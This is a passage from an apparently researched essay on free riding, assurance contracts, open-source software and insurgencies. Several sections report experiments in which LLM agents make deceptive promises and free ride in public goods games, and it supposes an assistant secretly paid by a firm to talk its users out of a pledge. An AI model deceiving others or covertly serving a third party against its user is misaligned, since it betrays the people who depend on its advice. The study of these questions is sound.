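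Forethought also describes a kind of free riding that only advanced technology would allow. A person who expects an offer could alter her preferences so that she no longer cares about the good. The contract's designer would then leave her out, and she would still get the result she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would fund the good. A user could already get a similar effect by telling her AI agent to report that she doesn't care. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best approach for now.

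### What people do when they can talk

Voluntary agreement has worked better in the laboratory than these models predict. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when there were more players. Talking beforehand did little to help them form an efficient coalition. In the five-agency example, the agencies would have to agree on which two stay out, and all five want to be one of the two.

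Talk has worked much better in games where everyone simply chooses how much to give. David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet in 2010 each pooled earlier experiments and found that it raises cooperation considerably. Balliet found a stronger effect in larger groups and when people talked face to face rather than in writing. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so it probably works because most people dislike breaking a promise to someone they have met. A professional whose assistant exchanges messages with other assistants has made no such promise herself. Even the larger groups in these experiments were tiny compared with 100,000 people.

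Agreement works best when it binds the whole group. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, found that players contributed significantly more when a unanimous vote committed everyone than when each gave voluntarily, in a game where they did not know exactly how much the group needed to raise. Those players were already in the group. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* found that when people could choose whether to join a coalition, few joined one that required members to do what was best for all of them together.

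Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) point out in *Entry or Exit?* that a right to stay out can also help cooperation, because it lets cooperative people choose one another as partners and threaten to leave a free rider. Neither would help the fee campaign much, since a free rider whose partners leave still pays the lower fee if they win.

### AI agents in the same games

Talking affects AI agents much as it affects people, at least in small groups. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put five copies of one model in a group and gave each copy 20 tokens a round. Each token given returned 0.32 to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The agents gave something on 59% of turns when they could not communicate and 92% when they could send public messages. With messaging, Claude agents raised their average contribution from 10 tokens to the full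 20.

The type of conversation affected how much agents cooperated. When agents could send only private messages, average cooperation was 70%, and Gemini agents cooperated 31.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% when they could not communicate. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to side deals and unenforceable promises. If they are right, Krier's agents would do better to bargain publicly. Even with every channel open, Qwen agents gave on only 62% of turns, and about a fifth of their messages containing promises were deceptive. Four Claude agents could keep one Qwen agent cooperating almost all the time without a manager. But in mixed groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, the two models least willing to give, both models drifted towards giving nothing by the 20th round unless a manager could punish them.

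Better reasoning may increase free riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free riders in public goods games. This fits the payoff tables, where an agent that reasons correctly about its owner's interest will conclude that it should contribute nothing.

AI agents may also fail to make deals that would benefit both sides. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. Each rule is sensible, but neither agent can see the other's, so they will never trade, however cheaply and quickly they negotiate.

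A few experiments vary the number of agents. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) compared groups of three, four and six, with each agent's return on a contribution fixed at 0.4. It found no clear evidence that group size changed how its treatments affected contributions. The range of group sizes is narrow, though, and fixing the return removes the main reason to expect larger groups to do worse.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* studies a public goods game in which the return on giving falls as the group grows. The game doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a giver gets back half of what it gives in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. Before play began, the models turned group-minded or selfish instructions into strategies written as computer code. The agents could not talk or make deals. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to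 copy whichever model and instruction had earned other users more. In the larger groups, selfish instructions took over because users whose assistants held back earned more than those whose assistants gave, and total welfare ended up low.

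## Can AI agents make binding pledges work at scale?

Selfish assistants did well in those simulations partly because the agents could not make deals. An *assurance contract* is a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its funding goal.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons people don't contribute to a public good. In his example, a town has to build a dike six feet high before the river floods. Some people stay home to free ride on their neighbors. Others would help but fear that the work will stop at four feet, which is too low. The mayor can reassure the second group by starting work only if enough volunteers turn up.

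Many people may be willing to contribute if others do. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) cites a review of laboratory games in which 62% of contributors cooperated if others did. A true free rider, however, would sign an assurance contract only if it would fail without her.

### A $20 pledge that needs everyone

Suppose each professional pledges $20 towards the $2 million campaign, and the pledges bind only if all 100,000 sign. One professional then faces these outcomes:

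| | Everyone else signs | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | Gains $180 | $0 |
| She refuses | $0 | $0 |

If a pledge binds only when everyone signs, each person's signature is decisive, so nobody can free ride. But if 100,000 people each sign independently with a probability of 0.9999, the chance that all of them sign is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.005%. For an even chance of success, each person's chance of failing to sign could be no more than about 1 in 144,000. Some accounts will belong to people who are ill, on vacation or no longer working.

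Doubt also reinforces itself. A professional who expects one person to refuse has no reason to sign, and if others expect her not to sign, they have no reason to either.

### Paying people when the campaign fails

Tabarrok's remedy was the *dominant assurance contract*, in which the organizer pays a refund bonus to everyone who signed if the campaign falls short. Let N be the size of the group, K the number of signers the contract needs, S the pledge, V the value of the good to each person and F the bonus. If fewer than K people sign, each signer receives F. If K or more sign, each signer pays S and everyone in the group gets the good.

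When K = N and V is greater than S, signing is better whatever the others do. A $1 bonus raises the professional's gain in the top right of the table from $0 to $1. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a man pledges $80 towards a good worth $100 to him, so he gains $20 if the contract succeeds and the bonus if it fails. The bonus removes free riding only if the contract needs his signature. It also does nothing about people who never see the offer. If one in 10,000 of the professionals missed it, the organizer would almost always owe the rest about $100,000 in total.

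Cason and colleagues tested refund bonuses with 280 students in groups of ten. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. During a two-minute campaign, students could pledge as often as they liked and watch the total rise. The last column shows the organizer's average surplus if a project that raised 300 cost only 273 to deliver.

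| If the campaign fails | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign | Organizer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 | 0 | 15 |
| Refund and 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 | 21 | 3 |
| Refund and 20% bonus on first-minute pledges only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 | 16 |

Bonuses for early pledges raised the success rate by more than half and paid for themselves. When every pledge could earn a bonus, students tended to wait until the last seconds and sometimes misjudged the total. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two bonus schemes, and they fell over the session under every rule. All the projects were worth funding, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses also help bad projects raise money.

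Refunds may matter less when contributions bring some return even below the threshold. In *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), which studied this case, almost all groups reached the threshold and the refund rules made little difference.

Group size also limits how far these results apply to the campaign. A student who valued a project at 100 could profitably close a third of the funding gap alone. But a professional would gain by covering the campaign's remaining shortfall herself only if it was less than $200 of the $2 million.

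### A $40 pledge that needs half

If the professionals pledge $40 each and the contract needs only 50,000 signatures, the campaign can succeed even if many of them don't sign. But a professional who stays out of a successful campaign now saves $200, while a signer gains only $160 after paying her pledge. She pays the $40 whenever at least 49,999 others sign, but her signature gains her the $200 only when exactly 49,999 do. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if exactly 49,999 others sign in at least one in five of the cases where she pays. If each of the others signs with a probability of one half, that happens in about one in 200 of those cases.

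In *Not It*, McEvoy observed the same temptation in groups of ten, where nobody paid unless enough people joined. When three had to join, groups reached the threshold 96% of the time. Requiring six also made free riding more profitable. Those groups reached the threshold 62% of the time, and most of the first people to decide opted out.

A refund bonus also helps in small groups of this kind. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok co-writes, describes an experiment in which several owners had to sell for a project to go ahead and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, groups with a refund bonus met the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without one.

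In a large group, the bonus becomes very expensive. If the organizer promised each signer $40 should the campaign fail, and self-interested professionals decided independently, the campaign would reach 50,000 signatures about half the time. The other half of the time, the organizer would owe almost 50,000 people $40 each, or about $2 million. Paying for the whole campaign outright half the time would cost the organizer no more.

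The online post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* explains why. With independent decisions, the organizer's expected income from pledges, after paying bonuses, is

value to the least keen signer × K × probability that exactly K people sign

For the fee campaign, that is $200 × 50,000 × 0.25%, or about $25,000. When people's values are uncertain and can be close to zero, income grows with the square root of the group's size, so a group four times as large raises twice as much. Tabarrok had written that income grows in proportion to the group's size, but the post's correction follows from his own profit formula.

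### Conditional promises between AI agents

AI agents could write, compare and check more detailed promises than most people would have time for. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's example of a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Ana and Ben, the translators who would each gain $40 if both paid for a complaint, could both submit this program. If Ben replaced his with one that never pays, Ana's program would not pay either, and he would gain nothing.

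The scheme breaks down if Ben writes the same rule in slightly different words. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of such programs, analyzing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. Later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will do the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that these designs can still be exploited, and cites research in which agents' ability to simulate one another also made new threats possible.

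Language models have made it easier to read an unfamiliar program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that read 100,000 pledges would misjudge about 12,000. Newer models should do better, but the test programs were not written to hide their behavior, and some pledges might be.

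A *mediator* spares the agents most of this reading. Players can let it act for them, and it follows a published plan that depends on who else has done so. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with contracts, reputation and repeated play, using six language models in games of two or three players. Without any such arrangement, every model refused to cooperate in single-round games. Mediators worked best, along with contracts that moved money between players, and cooperation rose further in a simulated population that copied the most successful models.

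Tewolde and colleagues also prove that, in any such game, a mediator can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to the one they would reach on their own. In the simplest plan for the fee campaign, the mediator pays on everyone's behalf if all 100,000 people delegate to it, and on nobody's behalf otherwise. This is equivalent to the $20 pledge and has the same 0.005% chance of success. If the plan tolerates some absences, people gain by not delegating, which is the problem Dixit and Olson describe.

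Software can improve the odds by choosing who can sign. Suppose a lottery picks 50,005 professionals, only they can sign the $40 pledge, and it still needs 50,000 signatures. If one invitee in 10,000 fails to sign by accident, about five should fail. For an invitee who expects the others to cooperate, signing brings a 17.5% chance of being decisive, which is worth $35 to her, and a 62% chance of paying $40, an expected cost of about $25. She therefore gains by signing, and the campaign succeeds 62% of the time. Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss draws of this kind, which game theorists call correlation devices, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*.

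The lottery depends on very reliable invitees. If one in 1,000 failed to sign, the best version would succeed only about 18% of the time. The organizer would also have to rule out a second draw, because a reluctant invitee might refuse, hoping the next draw would leave her out.

AI agents could also make it easier to check who kept their pledges. Pledges of money don't need checking if the money is in an *escrow* account, where a third party holds it until the contract succeeds or fails. A pledge to stop taking jobs is harder to check. Members of a small group can often see who breaks one, but among 100,000 people, each person's AI assistant would have to report on its own user.

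### Buying off 501 signers

Suppose 50,500 professionals are ready to sign the $40 pledge, some because they want to do their share. The campaign fails if 501 of them drop out. Each would gain $160 if it succeeded, so a $160 payment would fully compensate them for staying out. By paying 501 people that amount, about $80,000 in total, the firm can stop the campaign and keep $20 million a year.

| Ready to sign | Signers the firm must remove | Cost at $160 each |
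|---|---|---|
| 50,500 | 501 | $80,000 |
| 62,000 | 12,001 | $1.9 million |
| 100,000 | 50,001 | $8.0 million |

Extra signers raise the amount the firm must pay to win, but they also make each signature less necessary, so free riding returns. Even if everybody is ready to sign, the firm can win by paying two fifths of one year's revenue from the fee increase.

Economists have studied this tactic as *divide and conquer*. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, describes an established firm that keeps out a new competitor by signing exclusive contracts with just enough customers to leave the newcomer with too few to survive. The customers as a group would be better off with competition, but each expects the others to sign. In 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that the firm does even better if it can offer customers different terms or approach them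 one at a time.

The platform could pay much less than $160 each if it approached the professionals one at a time. Each one knows that if she refuses, the platform can go to another of the 50,000. If she expects enough of the others to accept, her own signature is worth little, and she may sell it for a few dollars.

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe an even cheaper method, in which promised payments change everyone's choice but never come due. They propose it for socially useful ends, such as getting two companies to adopt the same format. The platform could use it against the $20 pledge by promising $181 to anyone who turns out to be the only person to refuse. Refusing is then better than signing if everyone else signs, and no worse otherwise. If more than one person refuses, the platform pays nothing. Against the lottery, it could promise $161 to each invitee who refuses if exactly 49,999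 sign, and it would owe at most $966.

A refund bonus blocks the free version of this method, because signers then get money if the campaign falls short. But the bonus also lets the firm make the organizer lose money. If the organizer has promised $5 to each signer and the firm buys off 501 people, the organizer owes the remaining 49,999 about $250,000, roughly three times what the firm spent.

These calculations assume that people care only about money. A translator who is angry about the fee may reject the offer and publish it, and the news could bring in more signers than the firm has bought off.

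### Secret offers and enforceable pledges

If the list of signers is public, the firm knows whom to buy off and whom to punish by sending them fewer clients. Keeping the list secret means the professionals have to trust whoever counts the signatures. Cryptography can help by proving how many people signed without revealing their names.

A secret ballot discourages vote buying because a voter cannot prove how she voted. Pledges could be secret too, so that the firm would not know whether a person it had paid to stay out really did. The firm could instead pay only if the campaign failed, but one person has so little influence on the result that the offer would barely change her decision. Secrecy conflicts with program equilibrium, however, which relies on agents reading one another's commitments. The firm could read those commitments too by opening accounts on its own platform.

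The payments can also be secret. The platform might call one a loyalty discount, so the other signers would not learn until the deadline that their side was shrinking. Its AI staff could make 501 separate offers in minutes. The professionals' assistants can move quickly too, and if a signature is irrevocable, the platform has to reach people before they sign. But it could do so in advance by offering a lower fee in its terms to anyone who agrees never to join a collective pledge.

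Collecting $40 from each of 50,000 people through the courts is slow, so organizers rely mostly on escrow to enforce pledges. An organizer could also take a deposit that signers forfeit if they accept money from the firm, but would have to discover the payment first. Software on a blockchain could hold the money without a trusted organizer, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites research on the new security risks this brings.

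The law may also be an obstacle. US labor law restricts employers from granting benefits to sway a union vote, but it doesn't cover independent contractors such as these professionals. Their own pledge could be illegal if they promised to withhold work instead of money. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against independent lawyers who had jointly refused court appointments until their pay rose, treating the boycott as price-fixing. The European Commission issued more permissive guidelines in 2022, which allow some self-employed people, including those who work through platforms, to bargain collectively.

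### Whom the assistant serves

An assistant that is perfectly loyal to its user may make the firm's task easier. It would advise her not to sign the $40 pledge and to accept $160 from the firm for staying out. It would help the campaign only if she had told it that she wants to do her share, or if the contract made her pledge decisive.

The firm could stop the campaign by paying the maker of a disloyal assistant instead of paying signers individually. Suppose 5% of the 50,500 people ready to sign use one company's assistant, and it persuades a fifth of them not to sign. The campaign would lose 505 signers, enough to stop it. The users would find this hard to detect, because an honest assistant might give the same advice.

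Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, envisions AI agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make contracts cheaper to enforce and identities easier to verify, but they also expect firms to "design, integrate, and monetize" the agents. They think much depends on whether an agent works within one platform or across several. In the fee campaign, for example, a free assistant built into the platform's own app would know each professional's business best, but it would be the least suitable one to consult about a pledge against the platform.

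The professionals could reduce the risk by having their assistants only notify them of the pledge, then signing it themselves through a short program that anyone could inspect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that such code is much easier to check than a model's internal workings. This would protect the signature, but the assistant's advice about whether to sign could still be skewed. A lawyer who secretly took money from the other side could lose her license, but whether an assistant's maker owes its users the same loyalty depends on its terms of service and on consumer law.

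### What exists in late 2026

All-or-nothing crowdfunding is well established, and refund bonuses have done well in laboratory experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents those results as a challenge to the view that only governments can fund public goods. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that offering a bonus also signals to backers that a project is strong, because a weak one would probably have to pay it. At least one study has gone outside the laboratory. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) combined lab experiments with a pilot field experiment on paying farmers for environmental benefits.

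The AI side is less developed. Agents already cast votes for some token holders, but the tests described here of mediators and readable programs were games between a few models. Obadia's representatives are a research goal. None of these experiments included an opponent who could pay people to drop out.

Kickstarter's success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its backers usually receive the product they paid for. This gives them a private reason to pledge, which the professionals would not have.

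## Does open-source software show that dispersed people can match a firm?

Open-source software looks like a harder case for Olson than Kickstarter, because nobody has to pay to receive it. Programmers publish the code under a license that lets anyone use and change it. Almost everyone who uses the software free rides, yet projects that volunteers started have beaten commercial rivals. Linus Torvalds began Linux, the core of an operating system, as a student in Helsinki in 1991. By 2017 it ran 82% of the world's smartphones and had 99% of the supercomputer market, according to the Linux Foundation's *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report*. Wikipedia began using a similar approach to write an encyclopedia in 2001, and Microsoft closed its own encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009.

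### How volunteers divide the work

The classic account is the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002). Benkler argued that firms and markets both struggle to match people to creative tasks, because a manager has to guess who would be good at a job and a contract has to describe the job in advance. In what he called *commons-based peer production*, people choose their own tasks from those available. Each person knows her own skills, interests and free time better than a manager could. Some people overrate themselves, so successful projects have ways to check the work.

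Open-source-style collaboration suits only some kinds of work. The project must split into modules that people can complete separately, and most modules must be small enough for someone with little motivation to finish. Checking the pieces and fitting them together must also take little effort. In one of Benkler's examples, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sessions, a job that would normally go to full-time scientists with doctorates. He expected novels to be much harder to write this way.

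Donating money meets Benkler's conditions better than marking craters does. A $20 gift is small, needs no checking and adds easily to the total, but the fee campaign still can't count on raising $2 million this way. The conditions make contributing so easy that a small reward is enough, but people still need some reward. Some people enjoy marking craters and would do it even if nobody else did, while few enjoy paying $20 towards a campaign.

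### What contributors get in return

Many programmers contribute because they need the software to work. Suppose a bug costs a system administrator $500 a year in lost time, and she can fix it in an afternoon worth $200. She will fix it even if nobody else helps, because her own gain exceeds the cost, which is Olson's condition for acting alone. Sharing the fix takes her little effort, and if the project adopts it, she no longer has to reapply it to every new version. A million other users may benefit without contributing, but that takes nothing away from her.

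The web server Apache began when Brian Behlendorf, who ran *Wired* magazine's site, and six other developers pooled their fixes to an existing program because its owners were slow to respond (Lerner and Tirole, 2000, *The Simple Economics of Open Source*). By September 1999, it was running on 55% of publicly visible web servers.

Lerner and Tirole also emphasized later rewards, such as job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers. These motivate people most when others can see who did the work, effort affects the result, and the result reveals talent. Open-source code suits this well because a future employer can read exactly what an applicant wrote. Il-Horn Hann and colleagues analyzed three Apache projects and found that a higher rank among contributors was associated with wages 13% to 27% higher. Only contributors receive these rewards, so they are selective incentives.

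Benkler doubted that reputation explains much about why programmers contribute to open-source projects, and pointed out that Apache did not publish contributors' names. Lerner and Tirole wrote that Apache did credit every contributor on its website, even people who only reported a problem. Benkler's broader point holds either way, because even if programmers hope for better jobs, that hope may not explain why they choose one project over another.

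Reputation helps explain what volunteers leave undone. Documentation, technical support and simple interfaces for beginners impress other programmers less than clever code does. An institute set up to get this work done for the Perl programming language failed. Lerner and Tirole also cite a model by Justin Johnson in which having more potential developers doesn't necessarily make a program more likely to be written, because each developer has more reason to leave the work to others.

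### The small core and its employers

Anyone can propose a change to Linux, but a much smaller number of maintainers decide what goes in. Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the version released that February. Maintainers sign off the changes they accept from others, and ten people gave about 35% of these approvals. The table compares who wrote the changes with who approved them.

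| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Even if everyone in the "unknown" row was a volunteer, people without an employer wrote less than 14% of the changes. Their share had been falling for years. The Linux Foundation put it at 14.6% in its 2012 report and 7.7% in 2016, according to ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016). The foundation thought the most likely reason was that anyone who could get code accepted had little trouble finding a job.

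Companies pay for this work because they sell something that goes with it. Intel sells more chips if the operating system that runs on them is free. Lerner and Tirole expected such subsidies to stay limited unless the companies that benefited formed a consortium, since each would otherwise leave the others to pay. Linux now has a foundation with about 1,500 member companies, and a handful of them benefit enough to employ large teams of their own.

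Linux has many casual contributors, but they often don't stay long. Corbet found that of 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one version, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

The pattern extends well beyond Linux. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates the value of widely used open-source software, excluding operating systems. Rewriting it all once would cost $4.15 billion, according to *Study*, a news report on the paper in The Decoder. About 3,000 developers, or 5% of the total, produced more than 93% of that value, so the code each wrote would cost an average of about $1.3 million to replace.

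Their better-known figure is $8.8 trillion, the cost if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on assumptions. Chad Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that if free software vanished, one firm would write each package and sell it to the rest. By his reading, their study puts the value at only $177 million on that assumption. Whitacre accepts the $4.15 billion estimate, and authorship is concentrated whichever of the other figures is right.

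Open-source software has many users, but most of it comes from a group small enough for its members to recognize one another's work. Many of them earn a salary for it. This supports Oliver and Marwell's argument about critical mass.

### Wikipedia's small gifts

Wikipedia also has a small core of contributors. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that about 1% of its editors produced 77% of its content in its first ten years. Few of them can expect the work to lead to a job, and most use pseudonyms, so career rewards explain less of their effort than they do for software developers. Enjoyment, pride and standing among other editors probably matter more.

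Wikipedia's finances are harder for Olson's theory to explain. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, gets most of its money from millions of small donors, who could read every article without giving anything. But Wikipedia can survive on donations from a tiny minority because people read it on more than a billion devices a month, and running it costs well under a dollar a year per device. The fee campaign needs $2 million, or $20 per professional. If 1% of the professionals gave $10 each, it would raise $10,000.

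### Neglected upkeep

Many open-source programs have users but no core group of developers. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed, which let anyone read chunks of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. A programmer had forgotten to check the length of a message, a reviewer had missed it, and the flaw had been in released versions for two years. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

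The companies that depended on OpenSSL could easily have paid for more reviewers, but each left that to the others. After the disclosure, about a dozen of them, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to support such projects. Large companies could solve the problem once they noticed it, but neglected maintenance is hard to notice because a poorly checked program works as well as any other until someone exploits it.

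Ten years later, an attacker took advantage of a volunteer's exhaustion. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. The next year, other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin had told them about his long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door, which would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. By then the new versions had reached mostly test systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

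Benkler warned that a project must be able to defend itself against malicious contributors as well as incompetent ones. XZ had a kind of screening process, since Jia Tan earned trust through more than two years of competent work. A patient opponent can pass this test, and an organization with AI staff could run many such contributors at once. The open code also helped the defenders, because Freund could investigate a program his employer didn't own.

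### What AI changes for maintainers

AI has made it easier to find and fix faults. When Torvalds announced a test version of Linux on August 9, 2026, he called its large size the new normal, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). Many of its fixes came from reviews by AI tools. Such tools might have caught the missing check in OpenSSL.

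People have also used AI tools to send maintainers plausible but worthless submissions. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who reported that about 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop". Volunteers spent hours checking vulnerabilities that did not exist, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for genuine reports. Lerner and Tirole had warned in 2000 that too many poor submissions could overwhelm a volunteer staff.

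Projects differ in how they treat AI-assisted contributions. Linux's guidance says maintainers may give them lower priority or reject them without detailed review, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. Debian, which distributes a complete Linux-based system, voted to accept them if the quality is good enough, and made disclosure optional. A strict rule protects maintainers' time but makes it harder for newcomers to earn their trust.

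AI may also reduce the rewards for maintaining software. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI agent and letting it write the code. The agent picks open-source packages itself, so its user may never read a package's documentation, report a bug or learn who wrote it. Koren and colleagues modeled what happens if maintainers' income and recognition depend on direct contact with users. If a share v of use goes through AI agents, the reward per user falls to 1 − v of its earlier level. AI also makes new packages cheaper to write. But with their estimates, the number of new projects holds steady only if

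reward per user ÷ earlier reward per user ≥ (1 − v)^0.1

If agents account for 70% of use, the reward can fall by no more than 11%, but in the model it falls by 70%, as does the number of published packages. By the paper's formulas, users end up about 36% worse off, even though AI has made each package easier to use.

They calibrated the model with estimates from other settings, including one from video games, and did not measure a decline. The model's assumption about rewards fits some projects much better than others. Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages, earned money when people who came to read its documentation bought related products. Its creator reported that documentation visits had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people than ever were using the tool. Linux is much less exposed, because the employers who pay for most of the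 work don't need anyone to visit its website.

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with the projects their agents use, as music services pay artists by the number of plays. AI companies know which packages their agents load, so measuring use would take little work. But each company would prefer that its competitors pay. After Tailwind's creator described its losses, several companies, including Google, announced sponsorships. Organizations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time, according to a 2024 survey that Koren and colleagues cite. They can spend that time on whatever their own products need, which may not include a hobby project like XZ.

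### From making a program to opposing a firm

A bug fix is useful to its author even if nobody else contributes, while a complaint about the fee may achieve nothing unless thousands of others join in. Disagreement also does less damage to software projects. Programmers who reject a project's direction can *fork* it, copying the code and continuing separately. If half the professionals wanted the old fee back and half wanted faster payment, splitting up wouldn't get both groups what they wanted, and the firm could play them against each other.

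Hiring also affects open-source projects and campaigns differently. When Intel hires a Linux volunteer, her code stays public and she probably writes more of it, whereas the campaign would lose its best organizer if the platform hired her.

A community that makes and controls something widely used can sometimes use it as leverage. In January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia blocked its articles for a day in protest against two US copyright bills. About 1,800 editors had taken part in the discussion beforehand. Some 8 million readers used the site to look up their representatives' contact details, and Congress shelved both bills within days. Google and other large companies also opposed the bills, so Wikipedia's share of the credit is uncertain.

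A fork can also check a firm that changes its terms, as the platform did when it raised its fee. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database program, replaced its open-source license with a more restrictive one. Within days, developers started a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Redis offered an open-source license again the following year. The developers did not need to persuade the company or collect money from every user, but they had the backing of several of the world's richest companies, which sold services based on Redis and had a great deal to lose.

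The professionals could try something similar by building their own platform. With AI, a few dozen of them might write the software without waiting for the other 99,950. They could charge members a fee to cover running costs and exclude anyone who didn't pay, which would remove much of the free-rider problem. But copying the software would not bring over the clients or the reviews, and clients and professionals would each wait for the other to switch first.

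An assurance contract works better here than it did for the $2 million campaign. The professionals could pledge to move only if enough colleagues and clients moved too. If nearly all the clients left, a professional who stayed would have little work, and so no reason to break her pledge. But the platform would probably cut its fee as soon as it saw the pledges, and everyone who stayed would benefit from the rival that others had built.

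## What do insurgencies and protest movements show about weaker, dispersed sides?

Rebels and protesters have sometimes beaten opponents that had far more money, weapons and staff, even though free riding should tempt them more than it tempts professionals who risk some of their income by leaving for a rival platform. People who rebel against a government or an occupying army risk prison or death.

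### How often the weaker side wins wars

Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), measured a side's power by multiplying its population, P, by the size of its armed forces, A. He halved the stronger side's figure because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side (s) still outweighed the weaker side (w) by at least five to one:

(Pₛ × Aₛ ÷ 2) ÷ (P𝓌 × A𝓌) ≥ 5

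In 1965 the United States and its allies were stronger than North Vietnam by about 53 to 1. The stronger side won 71.5% of 200 lopsided wars between 1800 and 2003, but its win rate fell steadily over that period.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

These figures overstate the weaker side's success if they count a stalemate or an unfinished war as a loss for the stronger side, as Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article of the same title does. But the trend also appears in other data. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli studied 66 wars between foreign powers and insurgents (irregular fighters opposing a government or occupier). The foreign power achieved military success in 72% of the wars before 1946 and 48% of those after the Second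 World War.

Arreguín-Toft's explanation is that weaker sides learned to fight differently. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one tries to break its will, as guerrillas do when they avoid pitched battles and wear an army down. Stronger sides won 76% of wars when both sides took the same approach, but weaker sides won 63% when the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the rest. Arreguín-Toft thinks delay hurts the stronger side because its leaders expected a quick victory and have to escalate or look incompetent.

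However, strategy can explain only a small part of the trend. The two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of asymmetric conflicts in the first half of the 19th century and 22.2% in the second half of the 20th. If each combination of approaches had kept the same average result throughout, this shift would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by about six percentage points, but the share actually rose by 39 points.

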